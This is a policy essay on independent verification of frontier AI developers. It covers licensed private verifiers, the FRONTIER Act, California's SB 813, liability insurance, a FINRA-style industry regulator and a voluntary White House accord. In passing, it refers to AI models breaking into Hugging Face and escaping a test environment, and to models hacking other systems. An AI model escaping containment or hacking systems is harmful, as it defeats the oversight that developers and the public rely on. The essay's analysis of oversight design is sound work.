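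Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" to speed this up. It would be a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects financial auditors, and could pay staff more than the government does. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious failures. A public authority would have the final say over its standards. To limit capture, much of the non-profit's board would come from outside both the AI industry and the auditing profession, and several governments might share the power to appoint members.

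The new body could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access to the developer, much like the rechecks in Gujarat. This could be a stronger check than the PCAOB's review of auditors' files. Repeating an audit that took months would be expensive, and a developer would object to showing its secrets to another group of outsiders, so the body could probably repeat only a few audits a year. If auditors couldn't predict which ones, the chance of a repeat might still keep them careful.

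Illinois has no such body. Two California proposals, SB 813 and AB 1405, would give the state a role in licensing or registering private checkers, but Illinois's SB 315 leaves the developer to judge whether its auditor is competent. Officials who suspected that an audit report was too lenient would have to start from the redacted copy, and the law gives them no explicit right to see the evidence behind the report.

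## Licensed private verifiers: from regulatory markets to the FRONTIER Act

A more ambitious plan than Illinois's would have the government license private verifiers, set the outcomes they must achieve, and withdraw their licences if they fail. Clark and Hadfield (2020) developed this plan for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. Jack Clark was then at OpenAI and now works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. Parts of the plan have since become law in California and Connecticut, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, comes closer to the original.

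### How a regulatory market would work

Clark and Hadfield's plan has five steps.

1. The government decides what regulation must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, but not how to achieve it.
2. Private regulators, which can be businesses or non-profits, apply for licences. Each has to show that its methods will produce the required results and that it is independent of the companies it would oversee.
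3. Every company in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator. The company can choose which one, and can switch.
4. The private regulator writes rules, tests products, monitors its clients and can fine them.
5. The government audits the private regulators, and restricts, suspends or revokes the licence of any that don't produce the required results.

Their worked example is attacks on commercial drones that rely on AI. An attacker can fool image-recognition software by changing a picture in ways too small for a person to notice. In one experiment, a program correctly identified a panda in a picture, but after such a change it labeled the panda a gibbon with near-total confidence.

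In a regulatory market for drones, a city or a national aviation agency might limit how often such attacks succeed against drones in service. A private regulator would collect many kinds of attack, keep some of them secret from its clients, and test each client's software against them before the drones could fly. It could also help clients train more resistant software. The government would stage its own attacks to check the private regulator's work. San Francisco could accept a licence issued by Los Angeles, so that a private regulator wouldn't have to apply in every city.

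### Why competition might improve the checking

The licence would set the same minimum safety level for all private regulators, so they would compete on cost and efficiency. When Clark and Hadfield wrote, training drone software to resist attacks was expensive and could make the drones perform worse, so a regulator that found a cheaper way to reach the required level would win clients. They hoped this competition would draw engineers out of AI companies to build safety tools, and they expected rivals to expose each other's cheating. The government would oversee perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

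This depends on the government noticing when a private regulator's clients fall short. If it can't, the cheapest regulator will be the one that checks least, and companies will have a strong incentive to choose it. Clark and Hadfield drew this lesson from the credit rating agencies, whose ratings got worse as competition grew, according to one disputed finding.

Two existing schemes resemble the plan. In one, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and Brazil have since 2017 accepted a single private audit of a medical device maker's quality system instead of one per country. Officials watch some of the audits to check the auditors. Participation rose from 222 manufacturers to 2,711 in about 20 months, but Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to judge how well the audits worked.

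The other scheme covers lawyers in England and Wales. Under a 2007 law, a public board approves the bodies that regulate them, and there are now nine. Each mostly regulates one profession, such as solicitors or barristers, so a lawyer would have to qualify again to switch regulators. The regulators therefore had little reason to compete, and they have largely kept their old methods. An AI developer could be similarly stuck with its verifier if a new one needed months to learn how the developer works. In the drone example, the old regulator would have to hand over its test results when a client left.

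### Measuring a catastrophe that hasn't happened

Successful attacks on drones would be common enough for a government to judge verifiers by counting them, but catastrophes would be too rare. Suppose each client of a careless verifier has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each client of a careful verifier a 1 in 1,000 chance. If each verifier has two clients for ten years, the careless one has an 82% chance of a clean record (0.99²⁰) and the careful one a 98% chance (0.999²⁰). The government would most likely see two clean records and renew both licences. If a catastrophe did reveal the careless verifier, revoking its licence would be too late to prevent the harm.

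The government could instead measure something more frequent, such as near misses or how well a model's safeguards hold up against hackers. This might work for cyberattacks, since Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a state body can test for them. But as Khan pointed out, there is no accepted way to measure loss of control.

The updated plan in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) also lets governments set outcomes as principles, such as a "reasonably low incidence of accidents". Governments then don't have to choose a number, but an official still has to judge whether a verifier's methods satisfy the principle. That judgment requires much of the expertise the government hoped to leave to the market.

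Verifiers would also have very few customers in frontier AI. Clark and Hadfield warned that two or three companies developing one kind of AI could hardly support a competitive market, and Khan counts about five frontier developers. If three verifiers shared those five, each would have one or two clients and could hardly afford to lose one. The government would save little work by overseeing three verifiers instead of five developers. The plan looks better suited to the thousands of companies that use AI in banking or hiring, where harms are common enough to measure.

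### California drops the legal shield

Clark and Hadfield would require companies to buy regulation. *Liability for misuse of models* describes a voluntary version proposed by the policy writer Dean Ball, in which developers who met a licensed private body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the non-profit Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation. Fathom calls the private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom compared their work to a "crash test" of the product, rather than an audit of whether a company had done what it promised.

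Fathom backed California's SB 813, which lawmakers weakened in stages. The table follows the texts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

| Version | What approval by a verifier does in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| First AI version | Gives the developer a defence against liability if the model had a certificate when the harm occurred |
| Revised version | Makes the court presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless the victim proves otherwise |
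| Law signed in September 2026 | Counts as evidence "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

SB 813 became law without its legal shield, although AI Frontiers reported that the bill had failed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it as a voluntary scheme that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Lawmakers also dropped a planned state commission on AI safety and a clause that would have made SB 813 depend on passage of AB 1405, a separate bill to register AI auditors.

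California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide what a verifier must do to qualify and when to suspend one. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. A verifier can charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

The argument for a legal shield is that developers need a reason to join a voluntary scheme. But a shield weakens the legal claims of people harmed by AI systems. Under the presumption in the revised version, a victim would have had to obtain the developer's internal records, hire experts to explain them, and use them to overcome a certificate that the developer had paid for. A shield also makes a lenient verifier more dangerous, because the developer escapes lawsuits as well as scrutiny.

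The final law protects victims better but gives developers little reason to take part. Some may want a favourable audit to show customers or a jury. There may also be some demand from developers in Illinois, who could cite California's approval as evidence that their auditors are competent.

Connecticut chose something in between. AI Frontiers describes a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

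### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a national scheme, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Bullock wanted Congress to improve and pass. The FRONTIER Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its requirements increase with a developer's size.

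| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any amount | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check compliance |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the precautions are adequate |

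As in Illinois, a developer that spent billions but sold almost nothing would avoid the audits. The agency in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if dangerous models became cheaper to build, only Congress could extend the rules to smaller companies.

The yearly compliance audit is much like the one in Illinois. The licensed verifier is the larger change, because it could find fault with a developer that had followed a weak framework. It must report at least every six months and also assess models the developer uses only internally.

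### How the licences would work

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would get developers to correct problems and how it would keep its methods up to date. To grant a license, the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The July bill requires verifiers to disclose their funding, but leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules for the Under Secretary to write within 180 days.

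A verifier would lose its licence if it abandoned its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. It would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix, and been ignored. This last rule resembles Clark and Hadfield's idea of judging private regulators by results. It also gives verifiers a good reason to document in writing any problems they find.

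The government would see more than Illinois officials will. The verifier would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and officials could read it unredacted. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce earlier findings. If a different verifier did that assessment, it would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

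### Benefits that outweigh the risk

Under the July bill, precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. If B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause, a model passes when

B > p × L

Suppose a model should bring benefits worth $50 billion but might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the probability of catastrophe is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 10% the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently estimate the probability well enough to distinguish these cases, so a verifier that wanted to please its client could choose a convenient number without saying anything provably false.

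The test is also lenient in principle. A model with a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe would pass even if a cheap safeguard could halve the risk. The developer's profits may count among the benefits, while most of the loss would fall on other people.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told the Senate in September that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards. Fathom responds to such demands by arguing that AI is hard to measure and changes so fast that rules Congress wrote today would soon be out of date. Both could be partly right. The Under Secretary could set minimum precautions for well-understood dangers, such as model theft, and leave verifiers to judge the rest.

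Fines can reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 67-day breach could draw a fine as large as the one needed for deterrence in the earlier honest-audit example. But the verification section fines developers for refusing to hire a verifier, withholding records, skipping reports or lying in them, not for ignoring the verifier's advice. The Under Secretary could write rules on when a developer must correct a problem. Without such rules, the July text might leave a developer with inadequate precautions facing only bad publicity until the danger became an emergency.

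### Stopping a model in an emergency

A verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even if it is still in development. The order would work in stages.

- A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but not if the danger was too urgent.
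- The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence and decide within 30 days of the request.
- A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with fresh findings. It would have to contain written reasons, and the Secretary would have to publish it.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, or up to ten years in prison for someone who did it wilfully.

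This procedure is fairer than the one Anthropic got in June 2026, when it lost Fable 5 after a confidential letter. But courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 19 days, so a similar mistake could end before a judge considered it.

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes these orders as the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still restrict a model by giving a different reason. The June letter to Anthropic, for example, was about foreign military-intelligence users.

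### State law and the December revision

Bullock thought the June draft would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state AI laws. The July bill was narrower. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports it, says it would override new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI. The text bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" without defining "new". Developers could therefore have argued in court that Illinois's audits, which haven't started yet, count as new and can't be enforced.

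According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's revised version removes that problem because it doesn't override stronger state laws. It still relies on licensed verifiers, lets the government block dangerous models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who introduced the July bill, isn't formally a sponsor of the new one, though Trahan has said they are still talking. The rival MONITOR Act would also use private verifiers.

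### Who would choose the verifier

An AI Frontiers essay by a writer at the Institute for Law and AI objects that these schemes typically let developers pick and pay their own certifier. Under the July FRONTIER Act, developers would choose from a list of licensed verifiers. Licensing should keep out the worst verifiers, but a developer could still look for the most lenient of the rest.

The Gujarat experiment suggests assigning verifiers at random and paying them a fixed fee from a common pool. But a regulatory market needs companies to choose among verifiers, because that rewards verifiers for finding cheaper methods. Congress would have to give up some of that competition to make verifiers more independent, though there may not be much to lose when verifiers have about five developers to share as clients.

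The July bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and not even then if the verifier had followed the rules. Clark and Hadfield counted a similar exemption among the reasons credit rating agencies got away with poor work. The best argument for immunity is that few organisations would take the job without it, because one claim after a disaster could bankrupt a small non-profit. Congress could instead make verifiers liable for negligence up to a fixed amount, so that they would pay for careless work without being bankrupted.

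The software trade group BSA also objects that state verification schemes are premature. Experts haven't agreed on how to judge a frontier developer's precautions, so a state could approve verifiers whose methods don't work. This argument is stronger against Connecticut's pilot, where a certificate will help a company in court, than against California's law, which gives officials until 2028 to consult experts and puts no duty on developers. Waiting also has a drawback, because developers may have to hire auditors anyway. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, and no state or federal agency will have licensed one by then.

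### Making insurers pay for mistakes

The institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would examine a developer before offering cover and charge more if its precautions were poor. An insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the resulting claims, whereas a verifier with immunity would at worst lose its licence.

The institute (LawAI) adds that insurers may invest in safety that no single customer would pay for. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, which doesn't benefit its owner but does benefit a company that insures the whole street. Similarly, an insurer covering several AI developers could profit from research that made all of them safer.

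Insurance against AI catastrophes is hard to price because no AI developer has yet caused one, whereas car insurers can study millions of accidents. For $1 billion of cover, the expected loss is $1 million a year if the annual chance of a full claim is 1 in 1,000, and $20 million if it is 1 in 50. An insurer that couldn't tell which was right might charge so much that only the richest developers could afford cover, or refuse to offer it.

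Some insurers are already pulling back from much smaller risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers can't see which models a customer uses or whether its safeguards exist. CSIS adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers could price the risk but couldn't check customers' security well enough to improve it.

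AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests spreading the risk among investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. The price of the bonds would give the public an estimate of the risk, though investors have no more experience of AI catastrophes than insurers do.

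Insurance also stops working as a deterrent above the policy's limit, because an insurer that owes at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Insurers have little reason to inspect a developer whom the law shields from lawsuits, so a state that wanted them to inspect developers couldn't also offer the protection that Ball proposed.

An insurer would still need experts to inspect the developer, and could hire a licensed verifier. The developer would pay for the inspection through its premium, but the insurer would choose the verifier and would lose money if the verifier missed something.

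## FINRA and the proposals for a similar body for AI

Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would compete for developers' business. A rival plan would put all developers under one regulator, which they would have to join, fund and help to run. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. In the summer of 2026 Google, the head of its AI laboratory and the US Treasury secretary each backed a version of this plan, but that autumn the White House produced a voluntary pledge instead.

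### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit whose rules have the force of law for its members. It is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its own members while a government agency supervises it. FINRA's supervisor is the SEC, the stock market regulator. Congress authorised SROs for stockbrokers in the 1930s. Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Congress has since used them for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

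Compulsory membership gives FINRA most of its power. Thomas explains that a company can choose which stock exchange to list its shares on, but a brokerage has to join FINRA before it can trade securities. FINRA therefore covers more than 3,000 competing firms, and none can gain an advantage by staying out. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget.

FINRA writes the rules, but the SEC can reject them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself, though it rarely does.

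FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate suspected violations. They can seek fines, repayment of customers, suspensions and permanent bars. A bar ends a firm's business, whereas a company expelled from Responsible Care could have gone on making chemicals. A firm that loses a case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The public governors can't have a material business relationship with a member firm.

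### What FINRA catches and what it misses

FINRA punishes its members often. It reported about 450 new disciplinary actions and roughly $88 million in fines for 2023. It inspects every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. But these figures don't measure how much misconduct it misses.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses FINRA's public database of brokers' histories to study about 1.2 million people who worked in the industry between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a regulator's penalty or a customer complaint that ended in a settlement. At some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. People with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

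Employers did some of the disciplining, as about half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct. But 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year, often at a firm where more of their new colleagues also had misconduct records. FINRA had collected and published these advisers' records, yet most kept their licences. Some deserved to keep them, since a firm may settle a complaint just to avoid the cost of fighting it. The study had no comparison group of brokers under a purely government regulator, so it can't show whether such a regulator would have done better.

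An industry body may also overlook a practice that profits many of its members. In the early 1990s, dealers on Nasdaq, a stock market that FINRA's predecessor then ran, quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. Two academics, Christie and Schultz, reported in 1994 that dealers almost never used the odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. They found the pattern in ordinary price data that the industry's own regulator could have examined. The SEC later required the industry's regulators to reserve board seats for the public.

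FINRA's best-known failures were at the limits of its authority. Bernard Madoff paid earlier investors with money from new ones until his fraud collapsed in December 2008. Two months later the SEC accused Allen Stanford of a fraud involving about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from his offshore bank. A committee of FINRA's board reviewed both cases in 2009 and found that at least five sources had told FINRA or its predecessor between 2003 and 2005 that Stanford's certificates might be fraudulent. Staff had doubted whether the certificates were securities, and so whether they had the power to investigate.

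Madoff ran his fraud through an investment advisory business, over which FINRA had no authority. FINRA's examiners regularly inspected a brokerage in the same building, however, and the committee concluded that they had come across facts that, in hindsight, they should have pursued. The SEC had authority over the advisory business but also missed the fraud. Its inspector general found that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff over 16 years.

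An AI body with power only over released models would have a similar gap, since it couldn't have inspected the models that broke into Hugging Face. Thomas would therefore make developers test models they use only internally, and have examiners audit the whole process, from choosing training data to monitoring models after release.

### How much power a private body can have

American courts limit how much government power Congress can give a private organisation. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, such a body may help regulate, but a public agency must have the final say. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the arrangement for regulating horse racing because the supervising agency could only accept or reject the private body's rules. The following month, Congress gave the agency the power to change those rules.

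Enforcement is more contentious. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, through a fast-track procedure, and Alpine sued. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA couldn't expel Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Otherwise, a private body could put a firm out of business before any government official had looked at the case.

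The court did not decide Alpine's broader claim that FINRA's officials use government power without the appointment and removal procedures that the Constitution requires. One of the three judges would have gone further and halted FINRA's whole proceeding. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, which left the narrower ruling in place.

For AI, the ruling could matter most in an emergency. In Thomas's first version, from April 2026, the industry body could suspend a model that a developer had released without the required tests. A suspension of a few weeks is less drastic than expulsion, but a developer with one main product could argue that it would be just as ruinous. In the July version, the government supervisor suspends released models instead. This seems easier to defend in court, but it loses some of the speed that makes a private body attractive.

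Thomas also wants the industry body to be independent of the president. The Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a supervising agency will always be open to political control. Under Thomas's plan, only the private body's own board could remove its members. But that is close to what Alpine objected to, because the more a private board can resist the president, the easier it is to argue that it holds government power without answering to the government.

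### Four plans for AI

Thomas first proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, when the idea had little support in government. He suggested building on the Frontier Model Forum, whose members included every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI. He thought the forum lacked compulsory membership, legal authority and a government supervisor. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June made a more formal system attractive to developers, and other plans soon followed.

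| Plan | Supervisor | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April and July | A new agency in April, an expanded CAISI in July | Compulsory membership, a board with an independent majority, and power to examine and punish developers |
| Google, June | A federal agency, as with FINRA | Rules that also cover foreign models, and eventually countries recognising each other's tests |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, 14 July | Federal oversight | Industry-funded tests up to 30 days before release, voluntary at first and later compulsory |
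| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others, July | The SEC | An independent regulator for frontier AI modelled on FINRA |

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted his proposed body running before the end of the year. It would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations) says that once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to take part before releasing a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a separate plan, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing.

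A voluntary start would let the testers learn from their mistakes before a failed test could block a product. But while brokerages have to join FINRA, AI developers could stay out during the voluntary period, and those with the weakest precautions would have the most reason to do so. Somebody would also have to decide when the process had "proved itself". If the developers had a large say in that decision, they could delay the compulsory stage indefinitely.

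Thomas mainly criticizes the other plans for not explaining who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. His own plan has separate staff for designing tests and for enforcing them. A developer that disputed a finding would first enter talks to fix the problem, and a formal hearing would follow only if the talks failed. The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions.

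### A million dollars for an engineer

Thomas thinks a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, roughly eight times the top salary the EU's AI Office advertised in 2025. An industry-funded body could pay that much because federal pay scales wouldn't apply to it. It could also borrow engineers from developers to help draft rules, as INPO borrows staff from utilities, while its permanent staff would answer only to its board.

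In April he proposed that developers pay fees directly. By July he preferred a charge on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withhold a large part of the budget. A 0.1% charge on $200 billion of computing spending, for example, would raise $200 million, enough to pay for 100 engineers and leave half the money for everything else.

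He also claims that a body like FINRA could change its rules faster than a government agency. FINRA can make minor rule changes immediately, and an AI body could use the same procedure to replace a test that had become too easy for models, such as the British institute's Zero Energy range. A government agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and answer them before the rule can take effect.

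Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government regulator the same freedoms, but replies that it never has, while it has repeatedly created SROs. The PCAOB, which inspects financial auditors, complicates this argument. It is an industry-funded non-profit that can pay above the government scale, yet the SEC appoints its board and the audit firms have no right to elect members. Congress can therefore create a body that can pay for expertise without giving the industry a share of control. But this design does not easily secure independence from politics, as the SEC showed in 2025 when it pushed out the PCAOB's chair.

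### How to keep an industry body writing rules

An industry body left alone has little reason to keep improving its rules. Thomas expects it would write one set that satisfied the law and then stop. He would prevent this by combining the powers of two existing supervisors. The agency that oversees the electricity grid can order the grid's industry body to propose a standard on a particular subject, but can't do much if the proposal is poor. The SEC can write its own changes into an industry body's rules.

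Suppose the supervisor wanted a rule on how developers contain unreleased models during tests.

1. It would ask the industry body for a proposal by a deadline set in law.
2. The body's technical staff, with help from the developers, would draft a rule, and the board would vote on it.
3. The supervisor would approve the rule or send it back.
4. If the body missed the deadline or sent something inadequate, the supervisor would write the rule itself.

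Developers would rather write a rule they can accept than have officials write one, so the threat of an official rule should usually be enough. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid for whole industries rests on the same reasoning. To stop a hostile administration from abusing the power, Thomas would limit the subjects it covers, require public comment and written reasons, and let the courts settle disputes.

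The threat only works if developers believe the supervisor could write a sensible rule. The supervisor would also have to recognise an inadequate one, such as a containment standard that sounded strict but permitted the kind of test environment from which OpenAI's models escaped. Without its own experts, it would have to rely on the industry's judgement of whether a rule was adequate. So the government would need fewer experts under the plan, but it would still need some very good ones.

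This is why the choice of supervisor matters. Bessent chose the SEC, which has supervised industry bodies for longer than anyone else. But Thomas points out that it lacks the technical knowledge to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and lacks the security clearances that such work requires. It also missed Madoff's fraud in a field it had regulated for decades. Thomas would move CAISI's testers out of the government's standards agency and build the supervisor around them within the Commerce Department. He acknowledges that the department has traditionally promoted industry's interests. A new agency could avoid that history, but might take years to set up.

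### Who would control the board

FINRA has thousands of members, and no brokerage can easily dominate the rest. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, each with far more political influence than a typical stockbroker. He accepts that this concentrates power but thinks it also makes the members easier to watch, because a frontier developer couldn't hide among thousands of firms as Madoff could.

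Thomas's main defence against capture is a board on which independent governors outnumber those from industry by two or three. Nguyen and colleagues worry about "composition drift", in which the public's representatives gradually come to share the industry's priorities. On FINRA's 22-member board, the 10 industry governors need only two public governors to side with them for a majority of 12. With a margin of two or three, two votes would also be enough on Thomas's board, whatever its size.

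The industry governors won't always vote together, because a rule that is expensive for one developer may be cheap for another. Thomas counts on this rivalry to produce enforcement too, since some developer will usually benefit when the body holds a competitor to a standard. Rivalry should work well for a rule that one company already meets, but less well for a precaution that all of them find expensive. The Nasdaq dealers, for example, avoided competing for years on a practice that suited them all.

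In July Thomas dropped his idea of giving each developer a permanent seat. Members would instead elect the industry governors, so that no company would be guaranteed a seat it could use to push for rules in its favour. He would also let the supervisor, not the body, decide which developers must join, because existing members might otherwise set the criteria to suit themselves.

The rule for appointing new independent governors would weaken that protection. Each candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. Thomas wants independents whom the industry respects, but the rule would also let the industry governors reject anyone likely to be too tough. The supervisor could veto a candidate but couldn't appoint a replacement.

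Thomas also proposes a licence for the safety officers who sign off a developer's tests. An officer who approved a test dishonestly could lose the licence, and one who resigned in protest could take it to another employer. Boeing's delegates, many of whom feared for their jobs, had no such outside credential under the system that approved the 737 MAX.

### Secret findings and uncertain tests

FINRA's inspectors mostly handle financial records. Nguyen and colleagues point out that none of its inspections has ever produced a finding that was a national security asset. An AI body could produce one in its first week, such as a new way to attack a power grid. It would also have early access to every leading model, which would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

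If the body kept too much secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether its tests were any good, and it might turn into an extension of the intelligence agencies. If it avoided dangerous subjects, the government might first learn of a new threat from an adversary. Nguyen and colleagues would have the body publish general ratings, give detailed findings to the developer in confidence, and classify only the specifics of a dangerous ability. They want these categories settled before the first classified finding, because officials tend to expand secrecy when nobody has defined its limits.

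The tests may be a bigger problem. Checking whether a brokerage has kept customers' money separate from its own is fairly straightforward. AI is harder to test because the tests become too easy, results often come without any estimate of error, and a developer may change the model the week after a test. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring, and treat early results as provisional.

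Certifying a developer's process is more honest than certifying a model as safe, but a process can look good on paper and still produce an unsafe product. TÜV Rheinland, for example, approved the quality system behind PIP's defective breast implants. Someone still needs to test the product, even if the test is imperfect.

Nguyen and colleagues also compare industry funding to credit ratings that issuers pay for. They would let developers pay for shared testing equipment, but not for defining what "safe" means. Public-interest organisations would run the tests, and any funding agreement would guarantee them several years of access to unreleased models. Today developers usually grant access one release at a time.

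This is hard to reconcile with Thomas's plan to have the industry help write the rules because it knows the most. Nguyen and colleagues want to keep the industry's money out of standard-setting, since developers have the most to gain. One compromise would be to let developers' engineers advise on how to run a test, while people with no stake in the result decide what score is dangerous.

Foreign models would be outside much of this system. Thomas would bar American cloud companies from offering a foreign model that the body hadn't approved. The ban would cover most business customers, but he accepts that a determined individual could still get the model. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote on them. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would trust standards from an American body funded by American companies, and would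 reserve seats for allied governments.

### The pledge of 29 September

A body with FINRA's powers needs an act of Congress to make membership compulsory, give its rules legal force and let competitors cooperate without breaking antitrust law. Thomas suggested two steps the president could take in the meantime. The Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organise industry for national security, could protect a voluntary body from antitrust claims. The government could also buy AI only from developers that followed the body's standards.

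The agreement that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 was much thinner. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but some accounts call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign.

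The accord is under 400 words long and makes four substantive points, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies promised "robust internal controls" on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and promised to ensure that their models don't hack other systems in unintended ways. Internal teams would oversee this. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company would also use an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of its board would review the reports.

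Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, told AFP that an audit was the strongest tool in the document but wouldn't stop another hacking incident. He also thought companies couldn't simply ignore such a code while demands for regulation were growing.

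Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text. Companies often draft voluntary codes, and their involvement probably helped get six rivals to sign within days. But a company that writes the promises can choose ones it expects to keep.

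Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote Trump telling reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other". That description fits INPO, whose members inspect one another's reactors, better than it fits the accord. The companies agreed to hold regular meetings, but each would hire its own auditor and receive its own report.

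Supporters see the accord as a first step. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways, though it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify" the steps later, but Duball reports that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation.

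### A task force with 120 days

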